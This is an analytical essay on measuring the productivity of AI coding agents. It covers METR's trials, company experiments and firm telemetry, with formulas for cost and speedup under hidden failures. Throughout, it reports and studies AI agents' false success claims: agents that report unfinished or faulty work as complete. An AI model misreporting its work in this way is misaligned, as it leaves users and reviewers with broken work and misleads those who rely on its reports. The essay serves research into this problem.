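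The 1.12 figure probably underestimates that workflow's speedup, because many of the losing deliverables were usable. Lijo assumes that repairing an unsatisfactory deliverable could take anywhere from no time to as long as a complete redo, which gives a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. GPT-5 is no longer current, but review time would also limit the speedup from a better model. If review still took 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant model would make the work only 3.7 times faster. Both calculations leave out hidden failures because they assume that reviewers miss nothing.

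How much people check depends partly on how much they trust the agent. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another model. Of the 40 drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine available lines per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Based on the times given in the reviewer's instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Human reviewers may behave differently, but if people also check less when they trust an agent too much, they will measure as faster while missing more failures.

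### Cost per verified success

The same reasoning applies to money. Let *M* be the agent's bill per task, including the machine time spent on cleanup, and *w* the cost of a minute of human time. Let *d* be the share of false successes that somebody eventually finds and repairs. Assuming that people complete the work they do themselves, and with no separate check:

cost per verified success = (*M* + *w*[*a* + (1 − *q*)*h* + *qfdL*]) / (1 − *qf*(1 − *d*))

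The numerator is the average spending per task, and the denominator is the share of tasks that end up finished. A separate check would add its own time and repairs to the numerator and change the number of unfinished tasks, which affects the denominator.

Using the first example's values, with an agent bill of $2 and human time at $1 per minute, an analyst who believes the reports estimates a cost of $18 per task. If people find and repair every false success, the true cost is $42.30, compared with $60 for doing the work by hand. If nobody finds any of them, the true cost is about $24.70. This figure is lower because it excludes repairs, but 27 of every 100 tasks remain undone, and the formula doesn't count any harm they cause.

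For work without human involvement, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a simpler formula, the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and truly succeeds 63% of the time costs $3.17 per correct result. Dividing by the 90% that it reports as successful would give $2.22. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, allow failed attempts to cost a different amount from successful ones:

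cost per success = cost of a passing run + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × cost of a failing run

Here *p* is the true success rate. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the median completed run used 81,510. If those were averages and *p* were 63%, each success would require about 188,000 tokens, more than twice the average for completed runs alone.

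Both formulas assume that someone can tell when an attempt has failed and will try again. Li and colleagues state that theirs does not cover an incorrect result that someone accepts. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a broader model that adds human oversight and infrastructure to the agent's costs, with a factor for output that people reject and send back. The model has no measured constants yet, and that factor would not include a false success that nobody rejects.

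Changing what counts as a success can also change which agent looks cheapest. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on writing software together with mathematical proofs that it meets its specifications. The two weakest set-ups had the lowest cost per specification passed, at about $0.50. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had the lowest cost per fully completed repository, at $106, compared with $182 to $464 for the others. A buyer who paid per specification passed would have chosen the agents that were least economical at completing repositories.

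### Repairs that are late, fall on others or never happen

If a study ends before all the repairs are finished, it records only part of *qfL*. Suppose half of the repair time in the first example falls within the follow-up window. The study would then record 28.2 minutes per task and a speedup of 2.1, which is between the naive 3.75 and the true 1.5.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific problem in a merged one. About half of the fixes that appeared within 30 days came in the first week. A study that tracked changes for only one week after the merge would therefore miss about half of these fixes, and one that stopped at the merge would miss them all. Agents opened most of the fixes to agent-written changes, and people opened 27.4%. Each fix may therefore take less human time than if a person did all the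 work, although someone may still have to notice the problem and review the fix.

People outside the study may also have to do the repairs. If an employee sends a colleague a faulty report, the employee's records show a real saving, but the organization may have lost time. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't useful. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, each case took the recipient 1 hour and 56 minutes. But according to one of the researchers, quoted in AB magazine, that was only about 20 minutes longer than it would have taken if the sender had not used AI. Attributing the full two hours to AI would greatly overstate the loss. These figures are workers' own estimates, not timed observations.

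Repairs may delay other tasks even when the average time per task falls, because they may come as a few long jobs. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) simulated a team that needs an hour for each task by hand. With AI, the team spends half an hour reviewing each task, and 15% of tasks come back for lengthy repair. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but tasks wait longer in the queue unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time without AI. A study that reports only the average would not show this delay.

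A failure that nobody finds adds no repair time, but it reduces the number of tasks actually finished. In the first example, 100 tasks take 1,600 minutes of human time, but if the 27 false successes stay hidden, only 73 tasks are finished. That is about 22 minutes per finished task and a speedup of 2.7, before counting any harm from the failures. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that such failures will accumulate because automation is getting cheaper faster than checking is, which gives companies a growing incentive to use unverified work.

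### Hidden failures in human work

So far the model has assumed that people make no mistakes, which favors working by hand. Let a share *g* of the tasks done by hand also contain a hidden failure that takes *L* minutes to repair. The speedup becomes:

speedup = (*h* + *gL*) / (*a* + (1 − *q*)(*h* + *gL*) + *qfL*)

If *g* is 10% and everything else is as in the first example, the speedup is 1.7. An analyst who counted only the agent's hidden failures would get 1.5 and underestimate the speedup.

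If people and agents fail equally often, the errors cancel in the number of minutes saved but not in the speedup. Suppose 10% of both kinds of work contain a hidden failure. A task then takes 69 minutes by hand and 25 with the agent, so the saving is 44 minutes, the same as it appears without any follow-up. But the speedup is 2.8, not 3.75, because the same 9 minutes of repair adds proportionally more to the shorter time. If work by hand still failed 10% of the time, the apparent speedup would be too low only if work done with the agent had fewer than about 3 hidden failures per 100 tasks.

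Data on merged code suggest that the gap between how often agents' and people's work later needs fixing is often modest and may not always favor people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agent-written pull requests and 2.34% of human-written ones were followed by a fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If each fix took 90 minutes, the difference between the two percentages would add only about 1.2 minutes per pull request. But these counts include only problems that someone found and repaired in a separate pull request, and they come from agents in use in 2025.

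The direction also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reversed merged changes within 90 days about half as often for OpenAI's Codex as for human authors, and 1.3 times as often for Devin, another coding agent. Three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one large company, found more bug fixes after AI-written pull requests, but nearly as large an increase in new features. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the developers who submitted those changes may just have been busier.

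On some tasks, the extra errors can outweigh the time saved. Lijo reanalyzed an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. After accounting for errors in both groups, AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

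### When the bias is small or absent

False reports matter little when they are rare. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of office tasks such as sending emails, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 tasks, compared with 43% for the best agent of 2024. Even if it had reported every failure as a success, only 2.3% of all tasks would have been false successes. In the first example, that rate would add about 2 minutes per task and reduce the speedup from 3.75 to 3.3.

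The bias is also small when quick checks catch most failures before anyone counts the task as finished. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI in regulated firms, gives the example of extracting fields from documents, where checking is much quicker than doing the work. It contrasts this with work that depends on judgment, where checking can take nearly as long as making the decision.

Code is often easy to check too. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents reasoned without noticing their own mistakes in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the problems. Agents that operated ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because the programs gave less useful feedback. A false share measured in well-tested code may therefore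 be a poor guide to other computer work.

False reports don't bias a study whose clock runs until the work is verified and repaired, because the recorded time already includes *qfL*. Adding *qfL* again would count it twice. In the first example, such a study would correctly record 40.3 minutes. An analyst who then added 24.3 minutes for false reports would get 64.6 minutes and turn a speedup of 1.5 into an apparent slowdown. Lijo describes making this mistake in an earlier proposal, which added time for redoing failed work to times that already included the repairs. In simulations with a 30% error rate, the proposal's method understated the share of time saved by about 30 percentage points.

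Many studies will record the time spent on some repairs and miss others. An analyst then needs to know which repairs the measured time includes and should add only the time for the rest, which could be estimated by auditing a random sample of finished tasks. Adding the time for all repairs would count some of it twice and make the agent look less useful than it is.

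## Do randomized developer studies catch hidden failures?

Randomized trials of AI tools for developers catch only the failures that somebody finds before the measurement ends. In a trial that times each task until the code is ready to merge, a false success claim that the developer notices adds to the recorded time. In a trial that counts pull requests or completed tasks, the same claim can count as output. Few trials of either kind have measured defects found after a project accepted the code.

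### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports one of the most thoroughly documented trials, run by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers to do real work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other tasks, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and took an average of two hours per task.

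The work took place between February and June 2025. Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now far behind the best. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

The estimate allows for differences in how hard the tasks were. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

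log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + error

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. Adjusting for the forecast matters because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and comparing average times without the adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

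With only 16 developers, the trial is weak evidence of how AI affected developers elsewhere, even in early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated what repeated trials might find if their effects varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The 95% range ran from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%.

### What the clock recorded

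Developers reported two times for every task. The initial time covered understanding the problem, writing the code, testing it and preparing a pull request. The post-review time covered making changes a reviewer asked for and resolving merge conflicts. METR's instructions defined the total as all of the developer's active time until the project could merge the code.

If an AI tool reported a fix that didn't work and the developer found out before the merge, the measured time therefore included diagnosis and repair. This is the part of *qfL* in the earlier formula for human time that falls before the merge. The measured time excluded the reviewer's time, so if a reviewer spent half an hour exposing a false claim, only the developer's repair time counted.

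The measured times also included work on code that developers later threw away, which rightly counted against AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and wrote the solution without it.

Becker and colleagues also had people label 143 hours of screen recordings at about ten-second resolution. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. The 9% probably understates the time spent checking AI output, because testing and debugging AI-written code was labeled separately and many developers did not record themselves making small changes after a review.

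These developers checked more carefully than many of today's users seem to. In an exit survey, 75% said they read every line of the AI-generated code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour, partly because a bonus for each finished task might have tempted them to rush or lower their standards. A false report was less likely to go unnoticed in this study than in a session where the user only skims the agent's summary.

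Developers reported their own times, but this does not seem to have distorted the result. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on reported times.

The evidence that the finished work was equally good is weaker. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they could not. This might mean that AI-assisted pull requests arrived with more problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. Becker and colleagues thought the two sets of pull requests looked similar in quality, and every developer claimed to submit only high-quality work, but neither is a blind comparison. Otherwise, the researchers relied on the projects' strict standards and wrote that pull requests merged under them rarely contain mistakes.

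Twenty-seven tasks had not been reviewed when the study ended. Becker and colleagues assigned each one the average post-review time for its group. They then tried extreme assumptions, adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing to those in the other, and still found slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

The randomized study that found a 19% slowdown did not track defects after code was merged. If AI-assisted code hid more failures than code written by hand, the true slowdown was larger. The difference was probably small, because at the fix rates and 90-minute repair time used earlier, the extra repairs would add only about 1% to a two-hour task. Those fix rates come from other projects, however.

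A late repair could also have ended up in the wrong group. Developers added some tasks to their lists during the study, so a bug from an AI-assisted task could have come back as a new task. Random assignment might then have put the repair in the group without AI, where it would have counted as work done by hand. There is no sign that this happened often, but it could affect any trial that randomizes tasks rather than people.

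### Perceived and measured speed

After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that would mean 80 minutes with it, whereas the trial's estimate is 119. The perceived speedup was therefore 1.25, and the measured one was 0.84. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning experts predicting 38%.

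The developers misjudged AI's average benefit, but they had a reasonable idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time.

Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. False success claims could also contribute to this illusion of speed. An AI tool can quickly produce code that looks finished, and the developer may then spend the saved time on small repairs that are easy to forget. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

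A trial at Microsoft shows a weaker version of the same gap. *Dear Diary* (Butler and Haniyur, 2024) found that regular use of AI coding tools led developers to see them as more useful and enjoyable, but did not change how much they trusted the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found that 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, while telemetry showed no statistically significant differences. But the randomized comparison had only 51 participants, and the estimated effects on most measures were medium to large, so it may have been too small to detect a real gain.

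### METR's follow-up and the missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one. Developers again specified their tasks before random assignment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the results were unreliable evidence of AI's current effect.

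METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because the people who expected the most from AI avoided the trial. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

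Leaving one task out of a trial can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 1.9 times. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial would show no speedup. METR's method averages proportional changes, so the long task counts for less than it does in total hours, but leaving it out would still hide a 21% reduction in time.

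TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in the published data. AI reduced time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. That fits METR's explanation, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation because it produced a larger contrast. TFD then estimated a reduction of roughly 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favorable cases in the data. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large benefit, and no analysis can recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted.

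Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most lowers the estimate of its benefit, while overlooking defects in AI-assisted work raises it. Nobody has measured either error in this trial, so we can't assume that they cancel.

METR also reported problems with the tasks that did enter the trial, which it considered less severe:

- Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks in the group without AI, the remaining ones make work by hand look faster than it is.
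- For some developers, the quality of the finished work differed between the two groups. Some wrote different amounts of documentation or tests. If AI led them to add more, the extra time bought something useful and the trial understates the benefit. If they accepted worse code, it overstates the benefit.
- Developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some found it hard to say how much time a task had taken. Counting the whole wait would charge the task for hours that the developer spent elsewhere. Counting only the minutes spent writing instructions could leave out the effort of switching back and checking the result.

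People who run several agents at once may also rely more on each agent's report, because they watch less of its work. A trial that times only their active work would then record less time per task while more failures got past them.

Some participants also chose different kinds of work when they had agents, so the time saved on a task may differ from the value gained. METR (2026) made the same distinction in a survey of AI users. After talking with participants, METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it described its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

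### Fixed tasks with objective scores

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. The server had to pass automated tests, so participants could not finish just by believing their code worked. But they could see the tests, and Becker and colleagues point out that such a basic program probably resembled much of the AI's training data. Finishing it quickly is weak evidence about work in a large existing project.

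METR returned to the fixed-task design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. This speedup of 1.8 is relative to working with Opus 4.6, not to working without AI.

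In this design, the work ends after eight hours and the score is the script's running time, so nobody has to decide when the task is complete. If an agent falsely reports that it has made the script twice as fast, the claim does not improve the score. A participant who believes the claim and builds on it will lose some of the eight hours and probably end up with a slower script. The score therefore reflects the harm false claims do before the session ends.

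The design should also reduce the selection problem because every participant gets an AI model. People who refuse to work without one have less reason to opt out, and no one can withhold the tasks that suit AI best.

But running time covers only one requirement. A script can run faster because it does less training, so a scorer also has to check that the resulting model is equally good. Two scripts with the same running time can differ in how easily another researcher could understand or change them. If a script fails a month later on different hardware, its score stays the same. Many tasks also have no single number that measures whether the work is good. The speedup of 1.8 applies to one task and one level of performance, and it could be different at a level that takes two or twenty hours to reach.

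A better model may also have little effect on a cruder measure of output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers who lost access to Fable 5 and later regained it, a natural experiment in which outside events rather than researchers decided who had access. The share of their pull requests that were merged was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

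That finding does not contradict METR's pilot, because the share of pull requests that get merged could stay the same even if each one took half as long to write. The developers also used Fable 5 for only part of their work. They named it in 82.3% of their pull requests during the first three days it was available, but in only 26.9% after access returned. About 70% of the pull requests went to the developers' own repositories, where they could presumably merge their own work, so a merge there may show little more than that the author believed the change was finished.

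### Company trials that count completed tasks

The largest trials took place inside companies and measured how much developers produced. Cui and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. For two to eight months, some developers had GitHub Copilot and others did not. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week, made 14% more code updates and compiled their code 38% more often.

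These experiments counted pull requests as completed tasks. Becker and colleagues object that this measure is not fixed in advance, because AI might lead people to split the same work into more and smaller pull requests. They raise a similar objection to counting lines of code, since AI can write longer code that does the same thing. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour the work was forecast to take when they could use AI, although the difference was not statistically significant and the tasks took longer with AI.

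False successes add a further problem, since a pull request counts once whether or not it does what its author believes. Let *x* be the share of completed tasks in the AI group that are really unfinished, and *y* the same share in the comparison group. The gain in verified output is then:

verified gain = 1.26 × (1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*) − 1

If the same share of tasks is unfinished in both groups, the gain remains 26%. If 10% of the AI group's tasks and 5% of the other group's are unfinished, the gain falls to 19%. It disappears if the AI group's share rises to about 25% while the other group's stays at 5%. These shares are hypothetical, and a difference that large seems unlikely for Copilot in those years, when it mainly suggested code for a developer to read and accept. It is easier to imagine with agents that do a whole task and then report on it.

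Repairs can even increase the count of pull requests. If 10 of 100 pull requests contain a hidden failure and somebody later fixes each one in a new pull request, the count rises to 110, although the developers have completed only 100 tasks. A long trial does measure part of the harm from hidden failures, because people who are repairing old work have less time for new tasks. But in a company, a colleague in the comparison group might make the repair, which would reduce that group's output of new work and make the AI tool look better.

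Borg and colleagues note that the only indicator of code quality in Cui and colleagues' experiments was the build success rate, which is how often the software compiled and passed its automatic build. The rate was significantly lower with Copilot at Accenture, but did not differ when the three companies' results were combined. *AI and jobs* nevertheless lists the experiments as having found no loss of quality. A successful build is weak evidence of quality, since code can build without doing what the task required.

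The AI group compiled about 10% more often per completed task, which could mean that its members spent more time fixing errors or that they tested their work more frequently.

Some smaller company trials measured how long tasks took instead of how many were finished. Borg and colleagues describe an experiment at Google in which 96 developers worked on one realistic task, and those using AI finished 21% faster, though the effect was not significant after accounting for skill and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 participants solved short programming problems 42.3% faster with Copilot, and their code contained fewer bugs. Counting bugs is an improvement on counting finished tasks, but a short, self-contained problem gives an AI tool few chances to leave out a required part, which was the most common way of overstating success in the coding sessions described earlier.

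### Handing the code to another developer

*Echoes of AI* also reports a trial that timed the people who inherited AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In Phase 1, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In Phase 2, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to new participants, who had to add another feature without AI.

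If AI-assisted code had been harder to understand or full of defects, the second developers should have needed more time. The researchers found no significant difference in how long they took, in their test coverage, or in CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to maintain. The score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. A further analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was at most small and very uncertain.

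Phase 1 participants who used AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median. But the researchers had assigned people to AI partly according to their experience and preferences, so the comparison was not randomized. People who like working with AI may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their speed.

The trial is reassuring about the maintainability of working code, but it was not designed to find false successes. Only valid Phase 1 solutions went on to Phase 2, so no second developer spent time on a plainly unfinished submission, whereas in a company somebody would have had to deal with it. Participants also chose when to submit, and many took breaks, so the researchers replaced much of their recorded timing with their own estimates. The experiment also dates from late 2024, when most participants used AI assistants that suggested code or answered questions, so it is weak evidence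 about code from agents that work alone for an hour.

### Where a false report ends up

The trials differ mainly in what ended the measurement and in who decided that the work was good enough.

| Trial | What ended the measurement | Who or what judged the work | Later defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Code ready to merge | The developer, then usually a reviewer | Not counted |
| METR, follow-up | Task completed | The developer | Not counted |
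| METR, fixed-task pilot | Eight hours of human time | The script's running time | Not counted |
| Peng and colleagues | Task completed | Automatic tests | Not counted |
| Cui and colleagues | End of a trial lasting two to eight months | Whatever process each company used for pull requests | Could count as new tasks |
| Borg and colleagues, Phase 2 | Second developer submitted the code | The second developer | Counted only if they slowed that developer down |

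Suppose an agent reports a two-hour task as complete after the developer has spent 20 minutes on it, but a required part is missing. If the developer notices and spends an hour on repairs, a trial like METR's first one correctly records 80 minutes. A trial that counts tasks records this one but loses any others the developer would have done in that hour. In a trial with an objective score, the result is worse only if the missing part affects the score.

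If nobody notices the failure, the timed trial records only 20 minutes, and the failure enters the data as an unusually fast success. METR's method is sensitive to such cases because it averages the logarithms of the times. If 10% of the tasks with AI allowed were recorded at 20 minutes but really needed 80, the estimated time with AI would be 13% too low. Timing work until the merge therefore protects well against false reports only when people check carefully before merging, as the developers in METR's first trial mostly did.

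None of these trials randomized false reporting. Researchers randomly assigned access to AI or the choice of model, so the results reflect everything that came with it, including useful code, time spent waiting and work that looked finished but wasn't. Becker and colleagues found evidence that low AI reliability contributed to the 19% slowdown, and similar evidence for four other factors, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of the code. They could not determine how much of the slowdown each factor caused. An agent that never misreported its work might therefore have slowed those developers down too.

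## What do deployment data count as finished work?

Telemetry lets researchers follow hundreds of thousands of developers in their ordinary jobs, far more than they could recruit for any trial. The records show that somebody saved a change, merged it or closed a ticket. They rarely include the agent's report on its work or an independent check of the result, so researchers can only infer how many false successes the totals contain.

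### From the agent's report to continued use

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to build a feature that lets customers download all their past orders. The agent writes one that stops after the first 100 orders, tests it on an account with three, and reports that it works. It commits the change and opens a pull request. The project's automatic tests pass because they also use an account with few orders. A reviewer reads the code, misses the limit and merges it, and the team closes the ticket and ships the feature in its next release. Most customers have fewer than 100 orders, so they use the feature without trouble. The mistake may not surface until a customer with 400 orders files financial accounts that leave out 300 of them.

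Later counts generally exclude more failures than earlier ones, but even the last can include some, and each misses some useful work.

| What the study counts | False successes it can include | Useful work it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | Anything the agent wrongly says it finished | Finished work that the agent calls incomplete |
| Commit | Code that fails, lacks a required part or is in the wrong place | Answers and investigations that need no new code |
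| Pull request | The same, including changes that reviewers will reject | Changes that developers save directly to the main version |
| Merge | Faults that the reviewer missed or nobody looked for | Prototypes that helped a team choose a design |
| Resolved ticket | Live code that does only part of what the ticket asked | Small fixes that nobody wrote a ticket for |
| Release | Faults that tests and reviewers missed | Extra improvements packed into the same release |
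| Continued use | Faults that users have not noticed or put up with | Working software that few people have found |

Companies often count work as finished when it is merged. In *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, the software company Atlassian compared 3,400 code repositories, some of which had adopted its agent, Rovo Dev. Teams with the agent merged 19% more pull requests. Atlassian treats this as a measure of work shipped to production and lists quality among the things it will measure next. Until it does, we can't tell how many of the additional pull requests are faulty, like the download feature.

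A company can also turn the count into a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Such a goal gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces or approve each other's changes more readily, though they may not do either.

Counts that stop before code is merged can be even more misleading. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that builds and tests code automatically. Activity was heavy on feature branches, the separate copies in which developers prepare changes, but flat or falling on the main version of the code.

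### Code and completed tickets at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work from lines of code to resolved tickets. The August 2026 version of their working paper covers about 300 million events from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams, and combine coding activity with personnel data, calendars, tickets from systems such as Jira, and use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

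The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that adopt later or never. If pull requests rose by 30% at the adopting firms and 7% at the others, the tool's estimated effect would be 23 percentage points.

The comparison is fair only if both groups would have followed similar paths without the tool. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm took to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a pilot. Those delays plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm was growing. Still, a firm that expects a busy year might hurry the approval, or reorganize its teams while adopting the tool.

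After firms adopted agents, lines of code added rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. AI assistants, the earlier tools that suggest code while a person writes, had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5% on the same measures, and only their effect on commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues and epics. An issue is a ticket for a piece of work, and it closes once the team has put the code into use. An epic represents a whole feature or project. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant. The results rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Even at that limit, firms would have resolved about 9% fewer issues per pull request than before (1.12 divided by 1.23).

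Counting issues could hide a gain if each issue had become larger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. They found no change in the average predicted time. That check would miss improvements that do not affect the predicted time, such as better documentation.

A firm could also gain by resolving the same number of issues with fewer people. The study found no significant effect on employment, but the estimate for engineers was imprecise and ruled out only declines of more than 13.8%. If engineering employment had fallen by that much while output stayed flat, each remaining engineer would have resolved 16% more issues, so the data do not rule out a substantial gain per engineer.

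Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the revision covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, which the paper calls borderline. A French news report on the earlier results, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, said that agents produced more code but no more software, which now looks too pessimistic. But resolved issues still grew less than pull requests, so firms resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request after adopting agents.

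### Why reviewers send back more code

The missing output seems to be held up in code review. In the August version, review times rose, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. According to the French report, the increase in review time was 49%, and requests for revision nearly doubled.

Chen and Stratton explain this with a model in which AI changes both how much code developers submit and how good it is. If agents produce more drafts of lower quality, reviewers have more of them to read and more to correct in each. Their time then limits how much the firm can finish.

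A higher volume of pull requests could produce part of the pattern without any drop in quality, because each one waits longer if the number of reviewers stays the same. But a longer queue does not explain why a larger share of the changes needs revision, since overloaded reviewers might skim and ask for fewer revisions. The size of the changes does not explain it either, because lines of code per pull request rose by only about 6% in both versions of the paper. In the revised data, volume may account for much of the 59.9% increase in the time pull requests waited for a reviewer, but it is a poor explanation for the 58.5% increase in active review time.

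Stricter approval rules are harder to dismiss because they could cause longer waits, more comments and more revisions even if the code were as good as before. Woodruff notes that one of the 21 engineers interviewed for the study said their employer began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. If many firms did the same, reviewers would now be sending back code that they once accepted. One interview is not enough to tell how common such rules are. At that employer, though, faulty code prompted the rule, so stricter rules and worse code are overlapping explanations. Researchers could separate them by asking reviewers to judge pull requests without knowing whether an agent wrote them.

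False success claims could be one reason reviewers request more changes. A developer who believes an agent's claim that everything works may submit the code unread, which makes the reviewer the first person to check it. But reviewers would also request more changes if agents reported honestly and wrote mediocre code, or if developers knowingly submitted rough drafts. Telemetry that doesn't record what the agent told the developer cannot distinguish these cases.

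Whatever the cause, the extra revisions suggest that reviewers catch many failures before a ticket closes. If so, counting pull requests would overstate the benefit of agents more than counting resolved issues does. Woodruff had argued that teams tend to rubber-stamp AI-written code but withdrew the claim after reading the revised paper. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimated change was slightly negative.

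That is reassuring but incomplete, because bug reports cover only the faults somebody noticed and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff also suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

Checking the work also takes labor. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. A study that timed only the person submitting the code would show the labor saved on coding but not the labor added in review. Hiring more reviewers may not help much, since people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

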